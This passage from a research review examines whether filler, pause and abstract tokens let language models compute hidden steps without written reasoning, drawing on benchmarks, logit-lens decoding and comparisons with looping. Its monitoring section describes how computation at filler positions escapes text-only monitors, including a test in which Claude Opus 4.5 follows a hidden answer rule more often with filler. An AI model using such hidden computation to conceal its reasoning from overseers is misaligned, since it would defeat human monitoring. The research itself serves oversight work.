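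Six models improved only slightly, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on Math-500, a set of competition problems, and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even over five runs, a gain of 5.2 points is about eight more correct answers out of 150. The models presumably also wrote out their solutions, in which case a small shift could help at any of hundreds of steps.

Shi and colleagues placed their filler before the question, and this makes it possible to test their explanation on other models. Filler dilutes the attention of the answer position whether it comes before or after the question, so if dilution were the cause, both placements should help. For Opus 4.5, they didn't:

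| Filler for Opus 4.5 (the word "pause") | Change on multiplication | Change on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| After the question, not mentioned in the instructions | +9.0 | +5.9 |
| Before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Written by the model itself | +10.2 | +7.7 |

The changes from filler before the question could be due to chance. *Reading Between the Dots* reports the same contrast for open-weight models. So dilution could explain the small gain that remained in Qwen3-235B, but it does not explain the nine-point gains in Opus 4.5 well.

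In the second row of the table, Opus 4.5 did equally well when the instructions didn't mention the filler. This is evidence against prompt cues as the explanation, and it agrees with Greenblatt's tests of the wording. However, the examples still showed the model what to do with the filler.

An effect of position is harder to rule out. Filler after the question puts more distance between the question and the answer, which filler before the question does not. A model could conceivably do better with that gap, though no one has shown why it should. Researchers could test this by preventing the filler tokens from attending to the question in a model that gains ten points from filler. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run this test on Claude models because they don't have access to the weights.

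In another experiment, counting filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow an additional rule about its answers without making its multiplication less accurate.

### Attempts to train the skill

Qwen3-235B gained little from filler, so Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it to gain more. Finetuning on filler from Opus 4.5 raised accuracy by the same amount with and without the filler. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

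At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 32 problems. It could choose what filler to write before its answer, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. Training directly adjusted only the probabilities of the answer tokens, but it could still indirectly change which filler the model chose, because an answer's probability depends on the vectors at the filler before it.

The model soon began to use some kinds of filler much more than others. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 steps, but on arithmetic its choice of filler was still changing late in training. It also produced kinds of filler that it hadn't been shown, such as lists of cities and shapes.

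These preferences didn't show that the filler helped. After 114 training steps on multiplication, accuracy without filler or examples had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%. The NATO alphabet, which had raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training, now lowered it by 1.7. In a larger test of 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied to it, and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

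Reinforcement learning did slightly increase how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets a model consider several candidate answers within one forward pass, but they didn't test this. More varied guesses would also produce this increase.

The training may also have been too short, at about 117,000 attempts, each with a single reward for the final answer. When Langford and colleagues added pauses partway through pretraining, the model needed about 15 billion tokens to gain most of the benefit, and it had a target at every position. The small models that learned 3SUM with dots also needed worked examples of the intermediate sums. So the failure with Qwen3-235B shows only that briefly rewarding correct answers didn't teach one large model to use filler, not that large models can't learn to use it.

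### Practically no effect across 43 benchmarks

In *Think Fast*, Ward and colleagues tested whether adding filler or repeating the question in the prompt would lengthen the no-CoT time horizons they had measured. Filler made practically no difference overall, while repetition produced a modest gain for GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models.

Anthropic measured a similar gain from repeating the problem in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. On Greenblatt's competition problems, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 2.4 minutes when the prompt contained the problem once, and about 3.3 minutes with five repeats. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.6's high no-CoT score on the harder AIME 2025 problems to leaks into the training data.

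Repeats may help where filler doesn't because every word in a second copy can attend to the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives this explanation and reports that repeating the prompt clearly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and clearly worsened them in none. The tests used models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, with prompts that asked them not to reason.

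### How both studies could be right

An average over many benchmarks can hide a real effect on a few of them. If filler added ten points on three of 43 benchmarks and nothing on the others, the average gain would be 0.7 points, too small to notice in a plot of time horizons. Baherwani and colleagues would also have found little if they had averaged over only open-weight models. Across the seven open-weight models in their table, counting changed average accuracy by −0.6 points on arithmetic and +2.4 on multiplication.

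The effect should also differ between tasks, since filler adds no sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes this argument for both pause and filler tokens. Anthropic similarly believes, according to its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, that the model can get a limited benefit from filler such as "1 2 3", and that the extra computation must be almost strictly parallel.

The effect of filler on Kimi K2.5 depended heavily on the task. Counting did not help it on nested arithmetic. On systems of equations, *Reading Between the Dots* reports that the model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model wrote the filler as instructed, so the problems included may have been somewhat easier. The solution to a small system of equations can be written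 as a formula whose products can be computed independently, whereas nested operations mostly have to be done in order.

However, the same distinction does not hold for Opus 4.5, which gained slightly more on nested arithmetic than on multiplication. Five to seven operations may fit within its layers, so the problems may not have reached the limit the theory describes. Whether filler helps therefore depends on both how sequential the task looks and how close the model already is to solving it in one pass.

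Prompt length probably also matters. Adding 200 filler tokens to a 20-token question gives the model eleven times as many positions, but adding them to a 2,000-token problem gives it only 10% more. A long problem may also contain many easily predicted words, where the model can already do some of the computation. Many standard benchmarks have longer questions than "What is 4,217 times 3,806?", so filler would help less on them.

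The number of solved examples can also change the result, as it did for Qwen3-235B. But Greenblatt used ten in the main tests, as did Baherwani and colleagues, who still found no gain in many models. Differences in examples could therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies, but not the differences between models within one study.

Testing many kinds of filler also risks mistaking luck for a real gain. If 17 kinds were all useless, the best of them would still beat no filler by up to about 2.5 points on average, given 1,000 problems and an accuracy of around 70%. That is as large as many of Qwen3-235B's gains, and a study that fixed one kind of filler in advance wouldn't find them. Luck can't explain the gains of ten points or more in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the comparison between models used counting as the filler throughout.

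The effect of filler text is probably real but narrow. It is strong in some Claude and Gemini models on short calculations, and weaker or absent in most other combinations of model and task. In Qwen3-235B, at least part of the effect is unrelated to any work on the question.

### The models of autumn 2026

Developers' safety reports from September 2026 don't settle whether filler text helps newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, but none on filler or on accuracy without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it also gives no results on filler. Control and monitorability concern what a model leaves out of its written reasoning, not how much it can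 compute over blank positions.

GPT-6 Astra may not be comparable with the earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of the model. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that OpenAI had used looping. If the report is correct, some of Astra's long no-CoT horizon could come from the depth that looping adds. An experiment on filler would then need to fix the number of loops, because a model that ran more loops on longer prompts would gain depth as well as width.

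## What two open-weight models compute at filler positions

Accuracy scores can show that filler helps, but not what a model computes at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) examined the internal vectors of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In both models, the filler positions held numbers that depended on the question, and in DeepSeek V3, replacing their contents could change the answer. Qwen3-235B, by contrast, had kept its small gain from filler even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to the question.

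### Four tasks with known middle steps

Each task requires at least one value that the question doesn't state, so the researchers knew what to look for inside the model.

| Task | Example | Hidden value | Answer | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 128 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 80 | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
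| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | Chandigarh | h | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 129 | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

(The last two columns show accuracy without and with filler.)

The prompt contained five solved examples, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". For the task with one fact, the researchers kept only facts the model could recall when asked directly, so most failures came from combining the fact with the number. The systems of equations also defined variables irrelevant to the question. Kimi K2 received an easier version with smaller numbers, so the two models' scores on equations aren't comparable.

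On sums of two facts, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score by three points but changed many more answers than that. Counting filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers and, judging by the paper's significance test, made about 80 correct answers wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse on the task with one fact. Filler placed before the question had no effect. Another large open-weight model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and none on addition.

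Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, when it had to answer without that reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. Accuracy on equations also rose when the model wrote the filler itself. Of 1,300 attempts at writing 25 dots, 21% skipped the dots, 7% had the wrong number and 1% contained written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues excluded these attempts. Every remaining reply contained the same 25 dots, so writing them added no depth.

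### A relay from question to filler to answer

The researchers added up the answer position's attention weights for each part of the prompt, using 100 questions from the task with one fact.

In DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, the question's share peaked at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, the question received only 3% to 4% in that layer, while the filler received 13% when there were ten filler tokens and 18% when there were 100. The filler positions gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. Later filler positions also gave about a fifth of their attention to earlier ones. With filler, an indirect connection through the filler positions replaced most of the direct connection between question and answer.

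Dilution by extra tokens can't explain such a large drop. If the filler's 18% had come proportionally from the rest of the prompt, the question's share would have fallen only from 15.8% to about 13%.

### Reading values with the logit lens

To find out what the relay carries, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which Bharadwaj had applied to small models trained on 3SUM. Introduced in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the method reads a vector from an earlier layer as if it were the final one, which gives a score for every token. This can work because each layer adds to a running sum and so tends to keep information in a common format. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top-scoring tokens often started as nonsense or rough guesses and approached the final prediction over the layers. Nostalgebraist also warned that the vectors probably hold other information that the lens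 can't show.

For the sums of two facts, the researchers looked only at the scores given to numbers and checked how often the top-scoring number at each layer and position was the value they were looking for. The table shows where each value was easiest to read, for the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots.

| Value | Position | Layer | Share of questions where it was the top number |
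|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (such as 74) | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (such as 6) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (such as 80) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two facts don't depend on each other, and they are easiest to read at different positions in almost the same layer. The sum depends on both and is easiest to read eight layers later. Filler positions thus seem to let a model compute independent steps in parallel, while the dependent step still happens in a later layer.

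When the model answered wrongly, the facts usually still appeared at the filler positions, but the correct sum rarely did. When the scores from all filler positions were combined, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 22% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Both facts were among the top two for 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, partly because the sum wasn't taking one of those two places. The correct sum would be expected to be missing near the last layer when the model is about to give a wrong answer. The presence of the facts is more informative, because it suggests that the model recalled them but failed to add them. On questions about capitals, however, the hidden name was harder to find in wrong answers, so the model had sometimes failed to recall it.

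These readings come from versions of the models compressed to four bits per weight, but filler also helped those versions. Repeating the analysis of two-fact sums on DeepSeek V3 at its original eight-bit precision gave much the same pattern.

A number can be present at a dot without affecting the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal". Testing for an effect requires changing what is at the dots.

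### Transplanting one question's dots into another

Later positions can get information from a dot only through its keys and values in the KV cache, so Brauer and colleagues swapped these entries between questions.

The researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). They ran DeepSeek V3 on both, then overwrote the keys and values at the Mozart run's filler positions, in every layer, with those from the silicon run. They left the Mozart question unchanged. If the filler positions held no information about the facts, the swap should not have made 107 more likely.

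Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the cases where it had originally answered the other question correctly and this one incorrectly.

The equations gave a similar result. In 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, the other answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model switched to the other answer in only 6% of cases. Most of the changes produced a different wrong number. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend to the original question, so it receives conflicting information.

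For sums of two facts, the researchers also tested whether the positions where the logit lens could read a fact were the ones that affected the answer. With 50 dots, there were 53 filler positions, and the first fact was readable at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 moved the other answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler. Transplanting the remaining 41 moved it up only 12 places and never produced a full swap. The pattern was the same for the second fact, which was readable at 16 positions.

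So DeepSeek V3 uses what it stores at the dots. This doesn't prove that the stored information causes the gain in accuracy, because a model that gets no benefit from filler could still route information through it. A more direct test would be to replace the filler's keys and values with averages over many questions. The gain should disappear if it depends on information specific to each question.

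### Equation steps in the order of a single pass

The systems of equations provide the best evidence on depth because each step depends on the previous result. In the example with bec and cad, the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to map where such values appeared in DeepSeek V3 for 500 problems without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written reasoning.

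| What came before the answer | Where the values appeared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones |
| 25 dots | Spread over the dots, in the same order of layers |
| Written reasoning | Each one just before the position where the model wrote it |

The dots spread the calculation sideways without letting it start again from the first layer, as a written "79" would.

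The order of the layers only confirms what the architecture already implied, but the map also gives evidence about the method. DeepSeek V3 seems to compute 2(2 × 50 − 21) − 29 by following the chain, because values such as 79 and 158 appear in the lens readings. Those values would never appear if the model only used the shortcut of rewriting the expression as 4 × 50 − 71, where it can work out the 4 and the 71 independently. It might use the shortcut as well.

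One shortcut, which *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* also describes, is to prepare for every possible middle value. This is an unlikely explanation because cad could be any of several hundred numbers in these problems, far too many to give each its own dot.

Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers a single task, and they don't claim it proves that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

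### How a chain can gain without extra layers

The chain has only four operations, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. It solved 31% of the problems without filler, so the whole chain can fit into one forward pass. Studies of other models suggest why DeepSeek V3 often fails anyway.

One possible cause is crowding at the answer position. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied arithmetic without written reasoning. In the early layers, the researchers suppressed problem-specific calculations at the tokens before the last one. They then let information pass to the last token in only a few middle layers and forced all the remaining computation to happen at that token. Accuracy stayed high on many tasks. A model that works this way has to keep every intermediate value in one vector.

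Timing is another possible cause. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes silent reasoning as an internal chain of thought spread across a model's layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced such chains in six Llama and Pythia models with questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the performer (here John Lennon) first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the spouse (Yoko Ono) around layer 17. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second.

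To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it recalled both facts correctly when asked separately. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, then continued the pass so that the layers in between processed it again. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers led to the right answer. This figure counts a question as fixed if any choice worked, so it is an upper limit on what the method could repair. It still suggests that many failures came from steps happening at the wrong depth.

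Models may also leave part of their depth unused. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that many later layers only refine next-token probabilities, and that the calculation doesn't extend into deeper layers when problems are harder.

Together, these findings suggest how dots could help with a serial problem. In the example, several dots could find the definition of cad, fetch the 50 and compute 79 in the lower and middle layers. The answer position would then have less to keep track of, and could copy 79 from the dots and use its remaining layers for the last two operations. The model would complete the same chain within the same layers, but more reliably.

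This explanation is inferred from studies of different models, and the maps of DeepSeek V3 support only part of it, that the steps are spread over the dots in the expected order. The maps don't show whether 79 appears in an earlier layer with dots than without, as it should if the dots save layers. Another test would be to lengthen the chain one equation at a time and see whether the gain from dots vanishes once the chain needs more layers than the model has, as it should however many dots there are.

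### Decoding values that the model never writes

To draw these maps, the researchers had to know the right values in advance. Someone auditing a model usually wouldn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that starts from the internal vectors alone:

1. Save the vectors at every filler position and apply the logit lens to those from layer 30 upwards.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all questions, which removes tokens that always score highly, such as formatting symbols.
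3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One such list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "Np", "uranium" and "5". The hidden values were presumably 93 and 5, the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron.

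The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two tokens on the list and how often it was among the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two. The figures cover only questions the models answered correctly.

| Task and model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
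| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the researchers gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to around 1%, which suggests it wasn't just guessing numbers that suit the task. For sums of two facts, its accuracy depended on both the words and the numbers on the lists. With only the numbers left, accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as without a judge. When the researchers kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

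This makes the 82.3% for DeepSeek V3 less impressive than it looks. The question names the two elements, so finding "boron" at a dot doesn't show that the model has recalled boron's atomic number. The judge can use the name to pick 5 from a list of candidates. The equations are a stricter test because the judge can't infer values from their made-up variable names. On the equations, the procedure found the middle value about 82% of the time with or without a judge. When another token ranked above the middle value, it was usually the next value in the chain.

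DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not specifically trained to use filler tokens for computation, unlike the small 3SUM models in Bharadwaj's forum post *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*.

All four tasks have hidden values that are easy to name, and none gave the models a reason to hide their calculations. Brauer and colleagues list several things their method would miss or make out only with difficulty, including calculations in the attention patterns, information that doesn't correspond to any token, and goals such as an intention to deceive. They studied only two models in depth and tested the decoding on Kimi K2.5 on only one task.

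### What this means for monitoring

A monitor that reads only a model's text can't detect calculations at filler positions, since the dots look the same for every question. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether such calculations could serve a hidden purpose. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With counting as filler, it answered "N/A" for 44.5% of the odd products, up from 33.5% without filler. Filler gave no clear gain on two more complicated rules. The researchers don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

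The decoding results suggest that a monitor could read the internal vectors as well as the text, but outside researchers don't have access to those vectors for Claude, Gemini or GPT models. It is also unknown whether the method would work on a model that had learned to disguise its calculations.

The limit on depth offers some protection even without decoding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that AI systems should be able to reason in many successive steps while keeping the number of steps between readable outputs low. They call the longest such hidden chain the opaque serial depth. For a standard Transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate it, after rounding each logarithm up, as

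L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For a model of DeepSeek V3's size, adding 100 dots to a 100-token prompt extends the longest chain of dependent steps by only about 1%, while doubling the number of layers would double it. Filler can therefore hide a short calculation, but an ordinary Transformer still has to write down some of the steps when a task needs a much longer chain.

This protection depends on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues point out that looping weakens it, and that passing internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next could weaken it far more. A developer can calculate their measure before training because it doesn't depend on how readable the model's reasoning turns out to be. They recommend that developers publish the measure alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor the reasoning.

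Sheffield and colleagues also discuss why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. They think greater depth could have contributed, but public evidence doesn't establish the cause. Pachocki has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

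## Pauses tested against methods that add sequential steps

When blank positions raise accuracy, the model may just be making better use of the layers it already has. A more direct test of whether pauses can replace depth is to train the same model once with pauses and once with extra steps that each use the previous step's result. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison when it introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

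### Feeding the last vector back in

Coconut uses the vector from the last layer as the input at the next position, in place of a token's embedding, without first turning it into a word. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought.

Each thought needs a forward pass before the next can begin, so thoughts add depth just as written words do. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. With six thoughts it makes seven passes in a row, so the longest route from question to answer runs through 84 layers, compared with 12 when it uses six pauses instead.

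Nobody can say in advance what the right vector for a thought would be, so Hao and colleagues started from written reasoning and removed it in stages. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 loose pens, and sells them all at $2 each. With two thoughts for each step, the training example changes like this:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer (202) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 × 8 = 96, 96 + 5 = 101, 101 × 2 = 202 |
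| 1 | 2 thoughts, 96 + 5 = 101, 101 × 2 = 202 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, 101 × 2 = 202 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

(A final stage keeps six thoughts and also drops any steps left over in longer problems.)

The loss covers only the text after the thoughts. In stage 1, the thoughts are therefore trained to help the model predict "96 + 5 = 101", not to reproduce "12 × 8 = 96". Each thought is a vector rather than a chosen word, so the training signal can flow back through it to the passes that produced it.

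### How much comes from training

Hao and colleagues compared seven ways of training GPT-2 on the GSM8k word problems and two sets of logic puzzles built from made-up rules. In ProntoQA, the model must judge whether a conclusion follows from the rules. In ProsQA, which they created, it must find a path through a branching network of rules with many dead ends. The pause models had as many pauses as Coconut had thoughts.

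| Training | Added before the answer | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |
| Answers only | Pauses | 16.4 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 21.0 | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| Answers only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 76.1 ± 0.2 |
| Staged curriculum | Nothing | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 1.1 |
| Staged curriculum | Pauses | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.8 |
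| Staged curriculum | Continuous thoughts | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |
| Written reasoning | Chain of thought | 42.9 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.8 | 77.5 ± 1.9 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain comes from the curriculum, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 95.5% with nothing added before the answer. Neither pauses nor thoughts improved on that by much more than the spread between runs. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not limit the model on the two logic tasks. If so, a single pass through 12 layers is already enough for these tasks, and they can't show whether pauses replace depth.

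The GSM8k results are more informative. The curriculum alone added 5.1 points, pauses added another 2.5, and replacing the pauses with continuous thoughts added a further 10.0. Recurrence (feeding each result back in as input) therefore accounts for more than half of Coconut's 17.6-point gain. But it helped only when the model had first learned from written steps through the curriculum. Without the curriculum, pauses made no difference and continuous thoughts lowered the score by two points.

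The best evidence on depth is the ten-point gap between pauses and Coconut's thoughts under the same curriculum. Both models trained on the same data in the same stages and had the same number of added positions. Their inference compute is also close, since with a KV cache each added position goes through the layers once in either model. Coconut has higher latency because its thoughts need six more passes, while the pauses share one. The gap between Coconut and ordinary pause finetuning is 17.7 points, but 7.7 of those points disappear when the pauses get the same curriculum, so that comparison would overstate the effect of depth.

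### Repeating the comparison

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that other researchers who trained Coconut got similar scores, 34.2% on GSM8k and 96.3% on ProsQA. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) also repeated the pause comparison on GPT-2. Curriculum-trained pauses scored 26.4% on GSM8k and 95.4% on ProsQA, while Coconut scored 35.7% and 98.0%.

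The comparison also included a second recurrent method, CODI, which trains its thoughts to match the internal vectors of a model that reasons in writing. CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8k, with 41.8%, but reached only 80.0% on ProsQA, far below the pauses. So on ProsQA, recurrence gives no advantage without the right training and little advantage with it.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the added positions from the trained models. On ProsQA, neither the pause model nor Coconut got noticeably worse. On GSM8k, the pause model fell from 26.4% to 21.4% and Coconut from 35.7% to 7.7%. Coconut clearly relied on its thoughts much more, but some of its drop must come from the unfamiliar format, because the GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained with the curriculum but without thoughts had scored 21.6%.

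Another version of Coconut scored 30.8% with its thoughts and 39.1% without them. Its training kept mixing in examples from other stages, which include written steps. Without the thoughts, it may have gone back to writing out its reasoning, since its score was close to the 41.9% for written CoT in the same tests.

Hao and colleagues had also argued that continuous thoughts carry out a parallel search. After one thought on a ProsQA problem, Coconut spreads its probability over several possible next concepts, and after two it concentrates on those that lead to the right answer. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the curriculum-trained pause model, which has no recurrence. This suggests that pauses can represent several candidates at once just as well as continuous thoughts can, so the pattern is not evidence of added sequential steps.

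There is less evidence from models larger than GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, with matched training data and decoding settings. Pause tokens scored 33.7% on GSM8K and 14.6% on the MATH-500 competition problems, while Coconut scored 76.1% and 46.6%. These gaps are much larger than those in GPT-2. However, the pause baseline follows Goyal and colleagues' method, which has no staged curriculum, so Coconut's lead probably comes from both recurrence and better training.

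### Written tokens without meaning

A model can also add depth by writing tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces a version of this called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. It adds 64 new tokens to the vocabulary, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them before it responds.

The model chooses each of these tokens based on what it has computed so far, so they add depth as written words do, even though they look like filler. A choice among 64 tokens can pass on up to six bits.

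The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn a use for them. The warm-up repeats two steps three times:

1. The model trains on a question, a written chain of thought, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract positions can attend to the written chain, but the answer can't. Anything useful in the chain can reach the answer only through the vectors at the abstract tokens. In the first round the tokens are random, and in later rounds the model picks them.
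2. The written chain is gone. The model generates abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on that sequence together with the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model grading the responses.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The token counts include the response and any reasoning or pauses.

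| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | HotpotQA (F1) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Finetuned with pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Written steps removed in stages | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Written CoT with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
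| Abstract tokens, both | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

The full method comes within nine problems of written CoT on MATH-500 while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. On HotpotQA, it slightly outperforms written CoT with about a quarter of the tokens. The two smaller models show much the same pattern.

Token order matters in an abstract sequence, unlike in a row of identical pauses. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens instead lowered it to 84.6%.

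On the hardest test, though, abstract tokens did not replace written reasoning. The model used an average of 3,438 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition problems. At most 128 of these can be abstract, so more than 3,300 must have been ordinary text in its response. Its accuracy of 24.4%, against 25.6% for written CoT, is therefore weak evidence of how much depth the abstract tokens supplied.

The comparison with pauses isn't well matched either. The pause model had 128 added positions, as many as the longest abstract sequence, but no warm-up with written chains and no reinforcement learning. A model trained by removing written steps in stages, with neither pauses nor abstract tokens, scored 88.6% on MATH-500, slightly more than the abstract-token model after the warm-up alone. As in the Coconut experiments, a good part of the advantage over pauses seems to come from training on written steps.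 Testing a pause model with the same warm-up and reinforcement learning would show how much of the advantage comes from the sequential tokens.

The two studies of Qwen3-8B also differ on MATH-500, where the pause baseline scores 78.6% here and 14.6% in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. If the count of 142 tokens includes all 128 pauses, the responses averaged only about 14 tokens, too few for a worked solution. Differences in training data and in the starting version of the model might explain part of the 64-point gap, but it is so large that neither score reliably shows what pauses can do in a model of this size.

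### Three pauses or three more loops

Looping allows a closer match in compute, because each extra loop takes about as much arithmetic as one extra position per token. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small Pythia models on 26 billion tokens of text. One kind had three pauses after every token, and another ran its layers four times. Both used about four times the inference compute of a plain model of the same size.

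They also trained PonderLM, a method related to looping that Zeng, Song and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *PonderLM* (2025). After each pass, PonderLM averages the embeddings of the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. It adds this average to the original input and runs the model again. If the model splits its probability between "Nile" and "Amazon", the input to the next pass includes a blend of their embeddings.

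| Extra computation | Perplexity, 70M model | Perplexity, 410M model | Average accuracy on nine tasks, 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pauses after each token | 16.27 | 9.78 | 46.1% |
| Four passes through the layers | 14.98 | 9.72 | 44.7% |
| PonderLM | 14.40 | 9.72 | 45.3% |

(The accuracies are without worked examples.)

Loops were clearly better in the 70-million-parameter model. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference in perplexity almost disappeared, and pauses did best on the nine tasks. With five worked examples in the prompt, PonderLM scored 0.2 points higher than pauses, and pauses scored 0.6 points higher than ordinary loops. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so gaps this small are weak evidence, but the trend agrees with what Goyal and colleagues found in 2023, when pauses helped their larger model more than their smaller one.

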